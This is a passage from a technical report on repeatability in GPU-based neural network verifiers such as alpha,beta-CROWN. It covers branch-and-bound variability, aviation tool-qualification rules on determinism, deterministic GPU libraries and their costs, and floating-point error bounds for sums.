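The order in which the verifier processes subproblems matters if the property is false, because the search stops at the first counterexample. A batch of 64 may include the subproblem that contains the counterexample thousands of branches before a sequential search would reach it, or the verifier may bound the other 63 unnecessarily. Order can also matter for a true property if subproblems share information. BICCOS, which Ladner and colleagues list as part of α,β-CROWN, derives extra constraints from subproblems that the verifier has already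 proved and uses them to tighten the bounds of others. The search tree may then depend on which subproblems the verifier proved first.

### Performance variability in integer programming

Mixed-integer programming minimises a linear function of many variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Its solvers also use branch and bound and choose each split by scoring every candidate and taking the highest. Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe how strongly these solvers react to changes that should make no difference. For example, version 11 of the commercial solver CPLEX solved a sports scheduling problem called 10teams without branching on a Linux machine, but the same code needed 1,426 branch-and-bound nodes on a machine with a different architecture.

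Lodi and Tramontani attribute much of this variability to imperfect tie-breaking. No score that is quick to compute distinguishes all the branching candidates, so solvers often take the first of several equal ones, and a different order of variables leads to a different choice. Floating-point arithmetic can create or break ties, so the same program can take different paths on two machines. The earlier the paths diverge, the more the results tend to differ.

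In one test, researchers solved 67 problems 100 times each, shuffling the rows and columns before every run. Shuffling doesn't change the problem, but no problem behaved the same way in all 100 runs. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest for the most stable problem and 915 times as long for the least stable.

Lodi and Tramontani also ran CPLEX with two random seeds on a much larger collection. The solver uses the seed to break ties, among other things, so changing it has an effect like that of different rounding. The search path differed on 2,264 of the 3,121 problems (73%). The second seed was at least 10% faster on 581 problems and at least 10% slower on 588, while the average time stayed the same. The path also differed on all but one of the 236 problems that CPLEX solved with at least one seed and that took at least 1,000 seconds with at least one seed.

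The solver solved 3,051 problems within the time and memory limits with at least one of the two seeds. It failed on 17 of these with the first seed and on 35 with the second, so the outcome depended on the seed for 52 problems, or 1.7%. This neutral change of seed altered most of the search trees but only a small share of the outcomes. Gurobi states that a new seed alone is enough to change performance, and advises users who want to measure the variability of their own models to repeat the run with many seeds.

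Variability can also distort comparisons between methods. In another experiment that Lodi and Tramontani describe, researchers selected 38 problems that were difficult for CPLEX and added a redundant constraint, one that every solution already satisfied. They did this in nine different ways, and in eight of them the solver became faster, by up to 25%. The researchers had picked problems on which the original run was likely to have been unlucky, so almost any change to the search path, even one with no merit of its own, was an improvement.

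Better branching scores can reduce this variability. A change to CPLEX's score made the solver three times as fast and reduced variability by 36% on problems with no objective function, where the solver only has to determine whether a solution exists. These are the integer programs closest to verification queries. The percentages from integer programming may not carry over to α,β-CROWN, which computes its bounds differently, but both solvers vary because they choose between nearly equal scores.

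### Repeated runs of neural network verifiers

No published study appears to rerun α,β-CROWN many times with the same seed, settings and GPU and compare the bounds, trees or verdicts. Such runs take a lot of computing time on a large scale. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, on 79 image classifiers with up to an hour per query. The study used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time and reports no repeated runs.

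*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of test networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Its developers ran α,β-CROWN with several random seeds on two small convolutional networks and describe the results as stable overall. On one network, each query had the same outcome with every seed. The experiment tests how the seed affects verdicts, but search trees on such small networks have little room to diverge. It also cannot separate the seed's effect from that of rounding, because both may change between runs.

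There is also little evidence about how results differ between machines. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the 2025 verification competition found different results for the same verification on different hardware, and attributes this to floating-point errors. The paper's own experiments vary the seed used to train the network, so each run verifies a different network.

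*FocusBranch* (2026) reports the clearest repeat-run measurement, though for a different kind of verifier. Its branch-and-bound method tries to prove that no change to a few pixels, however large, can alter a classifier's answer. On one network, with up to five pixels allowed to change, the developers repeated a run of their method and a run of a rival tool, each with its settings unchanged.

| Queries verified | First run | Repeated run |
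|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 15 | 18 |
| Rival tool | 18 | 12 |

FocusBranch's rival was ahead in the first run and behind in the second. One repetition on one network is not enough to tell how often this happens, and some of FocusBranch's other results have wider margins. On a smaller network with the same five-pixel limit, FocusBranch verified 38 queries and its rival verified 26. Swings as large as those between the two runs would not erase that lead.

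The developers found that repeated runs almost always began the search the same way and bounded subproblems at about the same speed. They concluded that the difference between runs most likely came from later decisions in the branching strategy, so rounding may not have been the cause. They have since made the tool's search plan deterministic.

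## What certification guidance has asked of repeatable tools

Since 1992, aviation certification guidance has allowed a tool's output to go unchecked only if the tool is deterministic, but engineers and regulators have disagreed about what determinism requires.

### Same input, same environment, same output

DO-178B is a standard for aircraft software that the US organisation RTCA published in 1992. An applicant for a certificate has to show that the software meets the standard's objectives, many of which call for checks such as code reviews and tests. If a tool takes over one of these checks and nobody verifies its output, the applicant must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

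Under DO-178B, applicants could qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that give "the same output for the same input data when operating in the same environment". *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007) quotes this definition and points out that it does not cover how the tool generates the output. A verifier could add numbers in a different order on every run and still meet the definition, as long as the output stayed the same.

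The definition's strictness depends on what counts as output. Kornecki and colleagues raise this question for programs that generate source code. Two differently written pieces of code that behave identically are the same output only if output means behaviour rather than text. A verifier's output could likewise be the verdict alone or every bound in its log.

The definition depends just as much on the word "environment". A different GPU model is a different environment, so a verifier with run-to-run determinism meets the definition even if the bits of its results change on another model. It is less clear whether the environment includes other jobs on the same machine. If it does, a verifier that runs out of time only when the machine is busy still counts as deterministic.

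### The FAA's wider reading

In *Order 8110.49* (2003), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explained to its staff how to apply the rule. It called the strict reading "often too restrictive". Under the FAA's reading, a tool is deterministic if the applicant can establish that its output is correct. If the output for a given input varies, the applicant must show that every possible variation is correct. The FAA meant this for variation that the user cannot control and that does not harm the intended use of the output.

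Its example is a tool with a diagram editor. The user draws a diagram, and the tool stores the meaning in data tables. The output depends partly on the order of the table entries, which the user can't control. Nobody could qualify this tool under the strict reading, but qualification may be possible under the wider one because the applicant can still establish that the output is correct.

The order of the table entries is a hidden input, while the FAA's description of the strict reading refers to runs with the same "apparent" input. The order in which atomic additions arrive has a similar effect in a GPU verifier. But someone could copy the diagram editor's tables and rerun the tool on them, while a GPU normally keeps no record of the order in which its threads finished.

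For an input x, let R(x) be the set of all outputs the tool could produce. The strict reading requires R(x) to have exactly one member. The FAA's reading requires every member of R(x) to be correct, which neither implies the strict reading nor follows from it.

| Outputs for one input | Strict reading | FAA's reading |
|---|---|---|
| always the same, correct | met | met |
| always the same, wrong | met | not met |
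| varying, all correct | not met | met |
| varying, some wrong | not met | not met |

Repeating a run would never reveal the fault in a tool that always gives the same wrong answer. The tool would still fail qualification, because the applicant must also show that it works as intended.

Under the wider reading, R(x) includes outputs that no run has yet produced, so checking the results of many runs is not enough. The applicant needs an argument that covers every output in R(x). The proof that every permitted α and β gives a valid bound is such an argument, although it assumes exact arithmetic.

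The FAA made one exception, requiring any tool that affects the final executable image (the program that goes into the aircraft) to meet the strict reading. The Order gives no reason, but a related rule suggests one. Under DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, the developer must be able to regenerate the executable from archived source code, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) notes that the authority's engineer would typically choose to watch the regeneration. Identical bits make it easy to confirm that the regenerated program is the approved one.

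### On which side a verifier falls

DO-178B distinguishes development tools, whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, from verification tools, which cannot introduce errors but may fail to detect them. A neural network verifier returns a verdict on a network without changing it, so it is a verification tool. The FAA's examples of verification tools are programs that compare code with a standard, generate tests, run tests or track how much of the code the tests cover. They do not include a prover, but a false "verified" result fits the definition well because the tool has failed to detect an error in the network.

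The determinism requirement applied to both kinds of tool. An applicant using a verifier could have used the FAA's wider reading of that requirement, because a verifier's verdict does not become part of the executable.

This conclusion is less certain if the developers add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data. A different counterexample would then lead to different weights, and the weights go into the aircraft. The FAA classified tools by their effect on the product, not by when developers use them. In its example, a tool that inserts extra code for testing and removes it afterwards is not a verification tool if nobody checks the result, because it could have altered the original code. The Order does not cover training, so it is unclear whether feeding back counterexamples counts as an effect on the executable. An applicant can largely avoid the question by fixing the weights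 first and using only later verification runs as evidence.

Under DO-178B, verification tools needed less rigorous qualification than development tools. The FAA explained that an error reaches the aircraft only if development introduces it and verification misses it. This reasoning applies only partly to neural networks, because training often produces networks that violate the property in question, as in the MathWorks example with digit images. Safety therefore depends more heavily on the verifier.

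### How toolmakers tried to show determinism

Kornecki and colleagues studied tool qualification in an FAA-sponsored project, though their report is not FAA policy. Industry representatives criticised the determinism requirement because they did not know how to show that a tool met it, and the researchers concluded that it did not appear realistically testable. Most applicants admitted that they did not usually raise determinism during qualification.

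The evidence is limited. The project's first survey received 28 replies at an FAA conference and 14 more after a mailing to over 700 professionals, so the replies on determinism are best read as individual cases.

One vendor's code generator sorted each model's blocks by name before processing them, so that the way a user had built the model could not affect the output. This removes a hidden input, as a fixed order of addition does on a GPU. The vendor's evidence that the sorting worked was that the tool had processed over 6,000 models, which had tested its determinism only implicitly.

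Another vendor relied on non-regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of inputs and compare the results with earlier ones. It argued that the definition required no proof about the tool's internal behaviour. A respondent similarly argued for testing the output, because the tool runs on an ordinary operating system whose execution nobody can show to be deterministic.

Tests that repeat a run and compare the outputs can easily miss rare variation. Suppose a verifier's output changes in one run out of 100, independently each time. The chance that 20 runs all give the usual output is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. The choice of test inputs also matters, because some GPU operations vary only at certain sizes and settings, so results from one network may not apply to another.

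One respondent argued that it does not matter whether a tool takes a few minutes or an hour to generate source code, as long as the code is correct. That is reasonable for a code generator, but a verifier with a time limit may return "unknown" in the slower run.

For their own research, Kornecki and colleagues kept the strict definition and rejected the FAA's. They modelled a tool as a mathematical function and argued that a function, correctly implemented, cannot give two outputs for one input. This is true, but a tool can be a function of all its inputs and still have some that the user does not see. They also described the purest form of determinism as a one-to-one correspondence between inputs and outputs. No verifier could satisfy that, because it answers an unlimited number of queries with only three verdicts.

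The report covered development tools, particularly code generators. The FAA also required the strict reading for tools that affect the executable, so in practice the two positions differ less than they seem. The researchers' choice is therefore weak evidence against applying the wider reading to verifiers. They also suggested replacing "deterministic" with "predictable", which they thought would be easier to measure, but someone would first have to define how predictable a tool must be.

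### The rules in force

The FAA's wider reading is no longer current policy. *Software Approval Guidelines* (March 2018) replaced the earlier Order and deleted its chapter on tool qualification, along with eleven others. The FAA explained that it had either removed the topics of those chapters or covered them in two advisory circulars. One of these circulars, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), accepts DO-178C and its companion DO-330 as a method for qualifying tools, and its section on tool qualification does not repeat the 2003 reading. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recognises the same two standards in *AMC 20-115D*. An applicant can still cite the 2003 text, but only to show how the FAA once reasoned.

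DO-330 still addresses determinism. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, discusses TQL-5, the least demanding of the five qualification levels, in *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020). It says the applicant's plan should cover anything that may affect qualification, including how to ensure that the tool is deterministic. The Forum cites a paragraph of DO-330 for this but does not choose between the strict and the wider reading.

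Determinism does not appear to be a separate objective at TQL-5. In *Explicate '78* (2018), Holloway and Graydon of NASA identify 14 items of evidence that DO-330 calls for at that level. Six concern what the tool must do and whether it does so where the applicant has installed it, two concern version control, two concern quality assurance, and four concern dealings with the authority. One of the last four is an analysis of the tool's known problems, which would be an obvious place to consider a library's published list of nondeterministic operations.

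The level depends on how the applicant wants to use the verdict. DO-178C grades aircraft software from level A, where a failure would have the worst effects, to level E, which has no objectives.

| Use of the verdict | Software levels A and B | Software levels C and D |
|---|---|---|
| only for the objective that the tool checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| also to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

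An applicant might use a robustness proof only as evidence of robustness, or also as a reason to skip some of the usual tests. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that the second use removes one of several checks that could catch an error, so for the most critical software the tool needs stronger evidence. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box. Holloway and Graydon show that at TQL-4 the evidence must also cover the accuracy of the tool's algorithms and the testing of its requirements, which makes it difficult to omit rounding from the evidence for a GPU verifier.

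If another activity independently verifies a tool's output, the tool needs no qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020).

The 1992 definition also remains in use for some projects. The FAA lets developers keep their established DO-178B processes, including those for qualifying tools, when they develop new software. They must have used the processes on a certified product at the same or a higher software level, and the processes must have no known deficiencies and undergo no significant changes. If the processes include formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, the FAA must have accepted them on an earlier certified project. A company using a neural network verifier for the first time is therefore unlikely to qualify for this route. Under DO-178C, it should also apply DO-333, the supplement on formal methods.

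### Repeatability, reproducibility and records

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility, though the word "reproducible" often covers both. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements made within a short time under the same conditions, including procedure, instrument, operator and place. Reproducibility is the agreement between measurements when some of these conditions change, such as when another laboratory measures the same object with its own instrument.

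DO-178B's definition requires only repeatability, because it compares runs in the same environment. Run-to-run determinism is repeatability with zero tolerance, and GPU-to-GPU determinism is reproducibility with zero tolerance. Verdicts can be compared under either repeatability or reproducibility conditions. An authority that repeats a run on its own computer is testing reproducibility, so a tool could meet the strict definition and still give the authority different numbers.

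Aviation guidance deals with changed conditions mainly through records and renewed analysis. DO-178C requires an index of the hardware and software used in development, which the FAA says helps reproduce the development environment. Under the 2003 Order, the requirements for a verification tool had to state its operating system and any special hardware, such as particular processors. For a GPU verifier, a useful record would also include the GPU model, library versions, batch size and random seed, since each can change the result.

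Pothon explains that when a tool moves to a new workstation, the user can limit the analysis under DO-330 to two points: whether the developer's test environment still represents the one in which the tool now runs, and whether the user's own checks of the tool remain valid. The user can do this without the tool's developer. For a verifier that moves to a new GPU, the second point is likely to involve rerunning a set of earlier queries and deciding whether any differences in the results matter.

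## The view that a repeated run must give identical output

Under the strict reading of DO-178B's definition, an authority could check a verifier's evidence by repeating the run, and would have reproduced the evidence if the two output files matched bit for bit. If they differed at all, the applicant would have to find out whether something went wrong or something in the environment changed.

An exact comparison does not require anyone to choose and defend a tolerance, and it can catch faults that a tolerance would miss. Suppose a programming error raises every bound by 0.00005. A comparison with a run of the correct program, using a tolerance of 0.0001, accepts the faulty run, even though the error lifts a bound of −0.00003 above zero and so produces an invalid proof. An exact comparison fails at the first bound.

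A tighter tolerance can instead cause a correct program to fail a test. Shanmugavelu and colleagues point out that some tests of CP2K, a quantum chemistry program, allow errors of only about 10⁻¹⁴, but reordering a long sum can change the total by more than that.

A tolerance also leaves room for deliberate changes. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest company running models for paying clients could hide harmful changes among differences that a client dismisses as rounding. The concern applies to verification runs too, because an applicant for a certificate also has an interest in the result.

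Exact equality also makes it possible to find where two runs diverged. *Verde* describes a system for settling disputes over outsourced training in which each party records a hash, a short fingerprint of its data, at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, the parties find the first interval where their records disagree, rerun only that interval with finer records, and repeat until they reach a single operation. A referee with a modest computer recomputes that operation. With 20 records at each level, *Verde* puts the repeated work at under 6% of the original training. A verifier could hash all its bounds after every batch, so that an authority could trace a disagreement to one batch out of thousands. The method works only if two honest runs agree in every bit, because otherwise almost every hash differs.

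oneDNN, a library of neural network operations, has a deterministic mode to support "debugging, validation and certification", according to its manual page *Primitive Attributes*.

### The deterministic option in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN's deterministic option is a single switch. MathWorks documents it in one line, as the use of deterministic algorithms. Since the verifier does its arithmetic in PyTorch, the switch presumably turns on PyTorch's own deterministic setting. That setting makes some operations change their algorithm and makes others stop the program with an error.

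| Operation on a GPU | With PyTorch's deterministic setting on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and transposed convolutions | deterministic algorithm |
| Gradients of gather and index_select | deterministic algorithm |
| scatter_add, index_add and index_copy | deterministic algorithm |
| Gradient of adaptive average pooling | error |
| Gradient of three-dimensional max pooling | error |
| Gradient of bilinear resizing | error |
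| Running total of floating-point numbers | error |

The upper half of the table includes transposed convolutions and the gradients of lookups, the two main risks in bound propagation. The errors affect fewer networks, but many image classifiers end in adaptive average pooling. The counterexample search differentiates the whole network with respect to the input image, so on such a classifier it could stop with an error, which is better for certification than a number that nobody can repeat.

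Users can replace the errors with warnings, in which case the program continues with the nondeterministic algorithm. PyTorch warns that its fast attention kernels do this. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the manual for a reinforcement learning library, describes a "full determinism" mode that requires the user to enable settings at five layers of the software. The PyTorch layer of this mode gives only warnings, not errors. A log entry that records deterministic mode as "on" is therefore incomplete unless it also records whether the user chose errors or warnings.

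A repeatable run also depends on settings outside this switch:

| Setting | What it controls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | random numbers in PyTorch, Python and NumPy, each with its own seed | none |
| cuDNN benchmarking off | whether timing noise can change the choice of convolution algorithm | possibly slower convolutions |
| Fixed cuBLAS workspace | the working memory for matrix products | about 24 MiB of GPU memory, or possibly lower speed |
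| Filling of unused memory | the contents of arrays that the program never initialised | some speed |

Turning off benchmarking makes cuDNN select the same algorithm on every run, but this is not enough by itself because that algorithm may still use atomic additions, which the deterministic setting rules out.

NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026) explains that the library does not guarantee bit-identical results when several streams (separate queues of work on one GPU) are active, because it may then use a different workspace, or working memory, and a different implementation. If the user turns on PyTorch's deterministic setting without fixing the workspace configuration, PyTorch raises an error for the affected operations.

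Fixed-point emulation, an optional feature that builds double-precision products from low-precision ones, is another exception. It may need extra memory during the run. If the GPU has none free, cuBLAS uses ordinary arithmetic instead, so another job on the same GPU can change the output bits by using up the memory. The user can prevent this by reserving enough memory in advance. NVIDIA also states that cuBLAS adds the segments of a split sum deterministically, so its matrix products avoid the atomic additions of classic split-K.

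Even careful users have to rely on documentation that contains errors. PyTorch's list of affected operations includes index_add among those with a deterministic algorithm, but its general reproducibility guide uses it as an example of an operation that raises an error. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed a deterministic version of index_add, so the list is probably right. They also got an error when they requested a deterministic scatter_reduce, and concluded that the documentation may be wrong or incomplete. The safest way to check a particular network is to run it twice and compare hashes of the intermediate results.

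### Three levels for sums

NVIDIA's CUB library lets the programmer choose how repeatable a sum must be.

| Level | Identical bits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Not guaranteed | no promise | atomic additions in a single kernel |
| Run-to-run (default) | same GPU and launch configuration | fixed tree, with a second kernel for the block totals |
| GPU-to-GPU | different GPU models as well | accumulator with exponent bins |

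The lowest level is usually the fastest, especially for short arrays, where starting a second kernel would take a large share of the time. The default level uses the fixed tree, whose shape can change with the GPU and the launch configuration. The highest level must give the same total for trees of any shape.

It does this by grouping numbers by exponent, meaning rough size, into a fixed number of bins. Within one bin, the accumulator treats every number as a whole multiple of the same small unit. Adding them works like adding integers, which involves no rounding and gives the same total in any order. The accumulator splits any number that spans two bins and adds a part to each. It then combines the bin totals in a fixed order.

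The four terms 1, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ and −1 gave three different totals depending on the order of addition. Suppose 1 and −1 fall into one bin and the two small terms into another. In any order, the first bin adds up to 0 and the second to 2⁻²³, so the final total is always 2⁻²³, the exact sum.

Digits too small for the lowest bin are lost, so the total can still differ from the exact sum. More bins keep more digits but take more time. NVIDIA uses three by default and reports tighter error limits than for the usual pairwise sum, so this form of determinism does not reduce accuracy. On an H200 GPU, the strictest level takes 20% to 30% longer for large arrays.

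These controls cover only reductions, although NVIDIA plans to extend them to other algorithms. In a verifier, they could make the sum that gives the minimum over the input box reproducible, but not the matrix products and transposed convolutions that produce the coefficients in that sum. Programmers also have to call the routines through a new interface, so existing software does not gain the strictest level automatically.

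### Batches of different sizes

A deterministic kernel repeats its result only if it receives the same batch. Companies that serve language models cannot guarantee this, because requests from other users change the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose its most likely next word, and still produced 80 different outputs.

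Engineers have responded with batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms of each row in the same order at every batch size. Karvonen and colleagues note that if the model, software and device also stay fixed, a checker can rerun the model once and test for exact equality. However, a batch-invariant kernel cannot switch to split-K for a small batch, so it may leave processors idle. verl is more restrictive for one of its models, processing a single sequence at a time.

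A verifier needs batch-invariant kernels less than a language model service does, because all the subproblems in its batches come from the same query. With a fixed batch size and a repeatable search, a second run forms the same batches. The kernels become useful if an authority wants to recompute one subproblem's bound alone, or has a GPU too small for the original batch.

### Identical bits on another GPU

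An authority may not own the GPU model that the applicant used. One solution is to write every operation so that all GPUs perform its steps in the same order. *Verde* presents RepOps, an operator library that does this for single precision.

In a matrix product, each output is a separate sum of products. The order in which a GPU computes the outputs does not affect their values, so RepOps computes them in parallel. Within each output, it adds the terms one after another in a fixed order. It also replaces functions such as the exponential and the sine, whose results can differ between GPUs.

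The method assumes that the hardware follows IEEE 754, and it works only when each run uses a single GPU. RepOps covers the operations of two language model families, DistilBERT and Llama. These models have no convolutions, so someone would have to write more operators before a verifier could use the library on a typical image classifier.

Hawkeye instead leaves the GPU program unchanged and imitates NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU. This requires knowing the cores' unpublished rules for addition, which Badash and colleagues recovered using specially chosen inputs. In one test, the products were 1, −1 and a small power of two. The large terms cancel, so the correct sum is the small term, but the tensor core returns it only if it keeps enough digits. By making the small term ever smaller, the team found how many digits the core keeps. They used other inputs to find the order in which the core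 adds terms and how it handles surplus digits.

| Rule for half-precision inputs | Ampere GPUs (such as the A100) | Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | running total with 8 products, then the other 8 | running total with all 16 products at once |
| Binary digits kept while adding | 24 | 25 |
| Surplus digits | cut off | cut off |

The simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices and on products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. It is slow, but an auditor has to repeat a computation only once.

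Badash and colleagues tested Hawkeye on inputs in two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. Hawkeye does not yet cover single or double precision, which α,β-CROWN normally uses. It also leaves out convolutions, and the team has not yet built it into a complete model. So far, the work shows that a GPU's matrix arithmetic follows fixed rules that outsiders can reconstruct. This matters for certification records because an aircraft may stay in service long after a GPU model goes off the market.

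### The cost of determinism

The measured cost varies enormously. The figures below give the running time of a repeatable version divided by that of the usual one.

| Computation | GPU | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix product in RepOps | T4 | about 1.35 |
| Large matrix product in RepOps | RTX 3090 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Small matrix product (size 256) in RepOps | several | about 3 |
| Llama model with 1 billion parameters in RepOps, inference | A100 | 1.58 |
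| The same model, inference | T4 | 3.18 |
| Small graph neural network in PyTorch, inference | H100 | 1.8 |
| index_add in PyTorch | H100 | 12.6 |

The RepOps figures come from *Verde*. Its introduction reports an overhead of under 30% for large matrix products, which is lower than its measurements show. The last two rows come from Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who also found that training their graph network took 0.48 seconds with deterministic operations and 0.18 seconds without.

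Fixing the order of a plain sum reduces performance only slightly because a fixed tree of additions still keeps the GPU busy. index_add has to add many values at positions known only at run time, and atomic additions suit that pattern much better than a fixed tree does.

Convolutions matter most for image classifiers, and the evidence on them is more encouraging. *Deterministic Atomic Buffering* (Chou, Ng and colleagues) reports that NVIDIA improved its deterministic convolution algorithms because customers preferred them. In the paper's training tests, neither the deterministic nor the nondeterministic algorithms were faster for all layer sizes. Training includes a gradient computation that bound propagation also uses, the transposed convolution, so these results are fairly relevant to a verifier. But there appears to be no published measurement of how the deterministic option affects α,β-CROWN's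 running time, and figures for single operations cannot replace one.

Different hardware could reduce the slowdown from determinism. Chou and colleagues designed a GPU that collects atomic additions in small buffers and then applies them in a fixed order. In simulation, programs with many atomic operations ran 23% slower on average than on an ordinary GPU, while an earlier deterministic design had made some programs up to ten times slower. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also tested a Groq chip that fixes the timing of every operation in advance. It ran their graph network about 33 times as fast as the H100 did without determinism. However, two of the six researchers worked for a Groq company, and a result from one small network is weak evidence of how a verifier would perform on the chip.

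Running in deterministic mode can change a verdict by slowing the verifier down. Suppose a query takes 300 seconds in the ordinary mode and has a limit of 360 seconds. If the deterministic mode takes 30% longer, the query needs 390 seconds, and the verifier returns "unknown" on every run. The result is repeatable but doesn't show whether the property holds, so the applicant has to ask for a longer limit or a faster GPU.

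Applicants can limit the slowdown from deterministic mode by using it only for the runs they intend to submit. Similarly, ALICE O2, the software that reconstructs particle tracks for the ALICE experiment at CERN, leaves its deterministic mode out of the standard build because of the performance penalty. Developers recompile with the mode included when they want to compare runs, which lets them check intermediate results as well as the final number of tracks.

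### Repeating the search

Two runs of α,β-CROWN's main search loop will match if their arithmetic is identical. Both start with the same subproblem, and in each round the same list of open subproblems leads to the same batch, bounds, scores and splits, and so to the same list for the next round. This no longer holds when a decision depends on elapsed time. Some of the verifier's options switch to tighter bounds, or begin a new search for counterexamples, after a set number of seconds. A faster machine gets further before that point, so it builds a different search tree.

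Searches that divide a tree among independent workers need more control, since the workers finish in an unpredictable order. *Replicable Parallel Branch and Bound Search* (2017) proposes three properties for such a search:

- **Sequential lower bound:** the parallel search is never slower than the same search with one worker.
- **Non-increasing runtimes:** adding workers never makes the search slower.
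- **Repeatability:** repeated runs with the same number of workers take about the same time.

The first two properties in *Replicable Parallel Branch and Bound Search* exclude the slowdowns that Lai and Sahni found when they added processors.

In the journal version, Archibald, Maier and colleagues (2018) tested a search that respects the order of a sequential search on three kinds of combinatorial problem, using up to 200 processor cores. The median relative standard deviation of repeated running times stayed below 2%. For parallel solvers that ignored the sequential order, the figure exceeded 85% on knapsack problems. On several instances of finding the largest fully connected group in a network, the ordered search was 100 times as fast with many cores as with one.

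The ordered search was between 1.9 and 6.2 times slower than a highly tuned solver for the same network problem. Not all of that slowdown comes from the ordering, because Archibald and colleagues wrote a general framework in Haskell, while the tuned solver is a specialised C++ program. Their result also concerns repeatable running times rather than identical bits. Still, it shows that a parallel search can be fast and predictable if it controls the order of its work.

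Integer-programming solvers offer a similar choice. In CPLEX's deterministic mode, the threads wait for one another so that they exchange information at the same points in every run. Its opportunistic mode reduces the waiting and is often faster, but two runs may take different paths. Neither mode guarantees identical runs on different machines.

### Repeated errors, changed software and the clock

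If a deterministic program makes an error, it makes the same error on every run with the same input. Badash and colleagues give an example of summing four products in half precision: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact sum is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.002, but an L40S returned 0 because the small terms were lost when summed with the large ones.

If the small terms are negative, the exact sum is −0.002, but a GPU that cuts off surplus digits still returns 0. If a program then adds 0.001 and uses the result as a lower bound, it gets 0.001 and reports a proof, although the exact value is −0.001. Half precision makes the error unusually large, but single precision loses small terms in the same way. Repeating the run on the same GPU would give the same false proof every time. A different GPU might expose the error, but not if all GPUs were required to produce the same bits.

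Defenders of the strict view can answer that repeatability was never meant to establish correctness. DO-178B also required applicants to show that a tool works as intended, and a fault that recurs on every run is much easier to diagnose than one that comes and goes. An applicant can still test for sensitivity to rounding by changing the GPU, the precision or the batch size. This answer is convincing, but it means that the evidence that a "verified" result is true has to come from something other than identical output.

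Software changes cause more practical trouble. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results between releases or platforms, and cuBLAS does not guarantee them between versions. A routine update can therefore change the last digits of every bound without introducing a fault, and an exact comparison cannot distinguish such a change from an error. Karvonen and colleagues expect that checks of language models on varied hardware and software will therefore have to remain statistical. In their tests, over 98% of the words and word fragments matched between two systems with the same random seed, which is enough to detect a provider that has substituted a cheaper model. A proof cannot rely on such averages, because a single false bound can invalidate it.

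The usual remedy is to archive the complete software environment and keep a GPU of the original model. This is feasible for a check within months of the original run. After 20 years the GPU may no longer work, and the authority would need a fixed-order library like RepOps or a simulator like Hawkeye. Neither yet covers everything a verifier does.

A deterministic mode also does not control elapsed time. Two runs with a 360-second limit can match bit for bit on every batch they both complete and still end differently, because one completes 9,000 batches and the other 9,200, just enough to close the last subproblem. A work limit, which counts batches instead of seconds, would make both runs stop at the same point. Even without one, hashes of each batch would show that the first 9,000 match, and the authority could let the shorter run continue.

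## The view that outputs may vary if every possible output is correct

A certification authority cares about a "verified" result because it implies that the property is true. If a verifier is sound on every possible run, a "verified" result is true regardless of the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Reproducing an earlier run bit for bit would not strengthen the proof. This applies the FAA's wider reading of determinism to a verifier's bounds.

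Such a guarantee still holds on a new GPU or library version if the new arithmetic follows the same rounding rules. Developers can also keep their fast kernels. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) rejects bit-for-bit replay of outsourced computations partly because it would require giving up mature vendor libraries and redesigning parallel sums by hand.

Test runs cannot cover every order of addition, so the verifier needs a bound on the rounding error that holds for all of them.

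### An error bound for any order of addition

When a computer rounds to nearest, the computed value of a + b is (a + b)(1 + δ), where the relative error δ is between −u and u. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order. Each number takes part in at most n − 1 of them, directly or inside a partial sum, and each one multiplies it by another factor 1 + δ. The computed total therefore equals the exact total of slightly altered terms xᵢ(1 + θᵢ), where no θᵢ is larger in size than

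γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

provided that (n − 1)u is below 1. Adding up the alterations gives the error bound:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

The order of addition affects only how many rounding factors each number picks up. When n numbers are added from left to right, the first two pick up n − 1 factors each, while in a balanced tree of 1,000 numbers each one picks up about ten. No order gives a number more than n − 1 factors, so the bound covers fixed trees, atomic additions and any mixture of the two. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the same holds for the sums of products in a matrix product. Each multiplication adds one more rounding, so n replaces n − 1. Fused multiply-adds only remove roundings, so the bound still holds.

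Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10. In single precision, γ is 999 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00006, so the error is at most about 0.0006. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.001 from this sum, the exact value is at least 0.0004 and the proof holds, whatever order the GPU added the terms in. A computed value of 0.0003 isn't enough for a proof, because the exact value could be negative.

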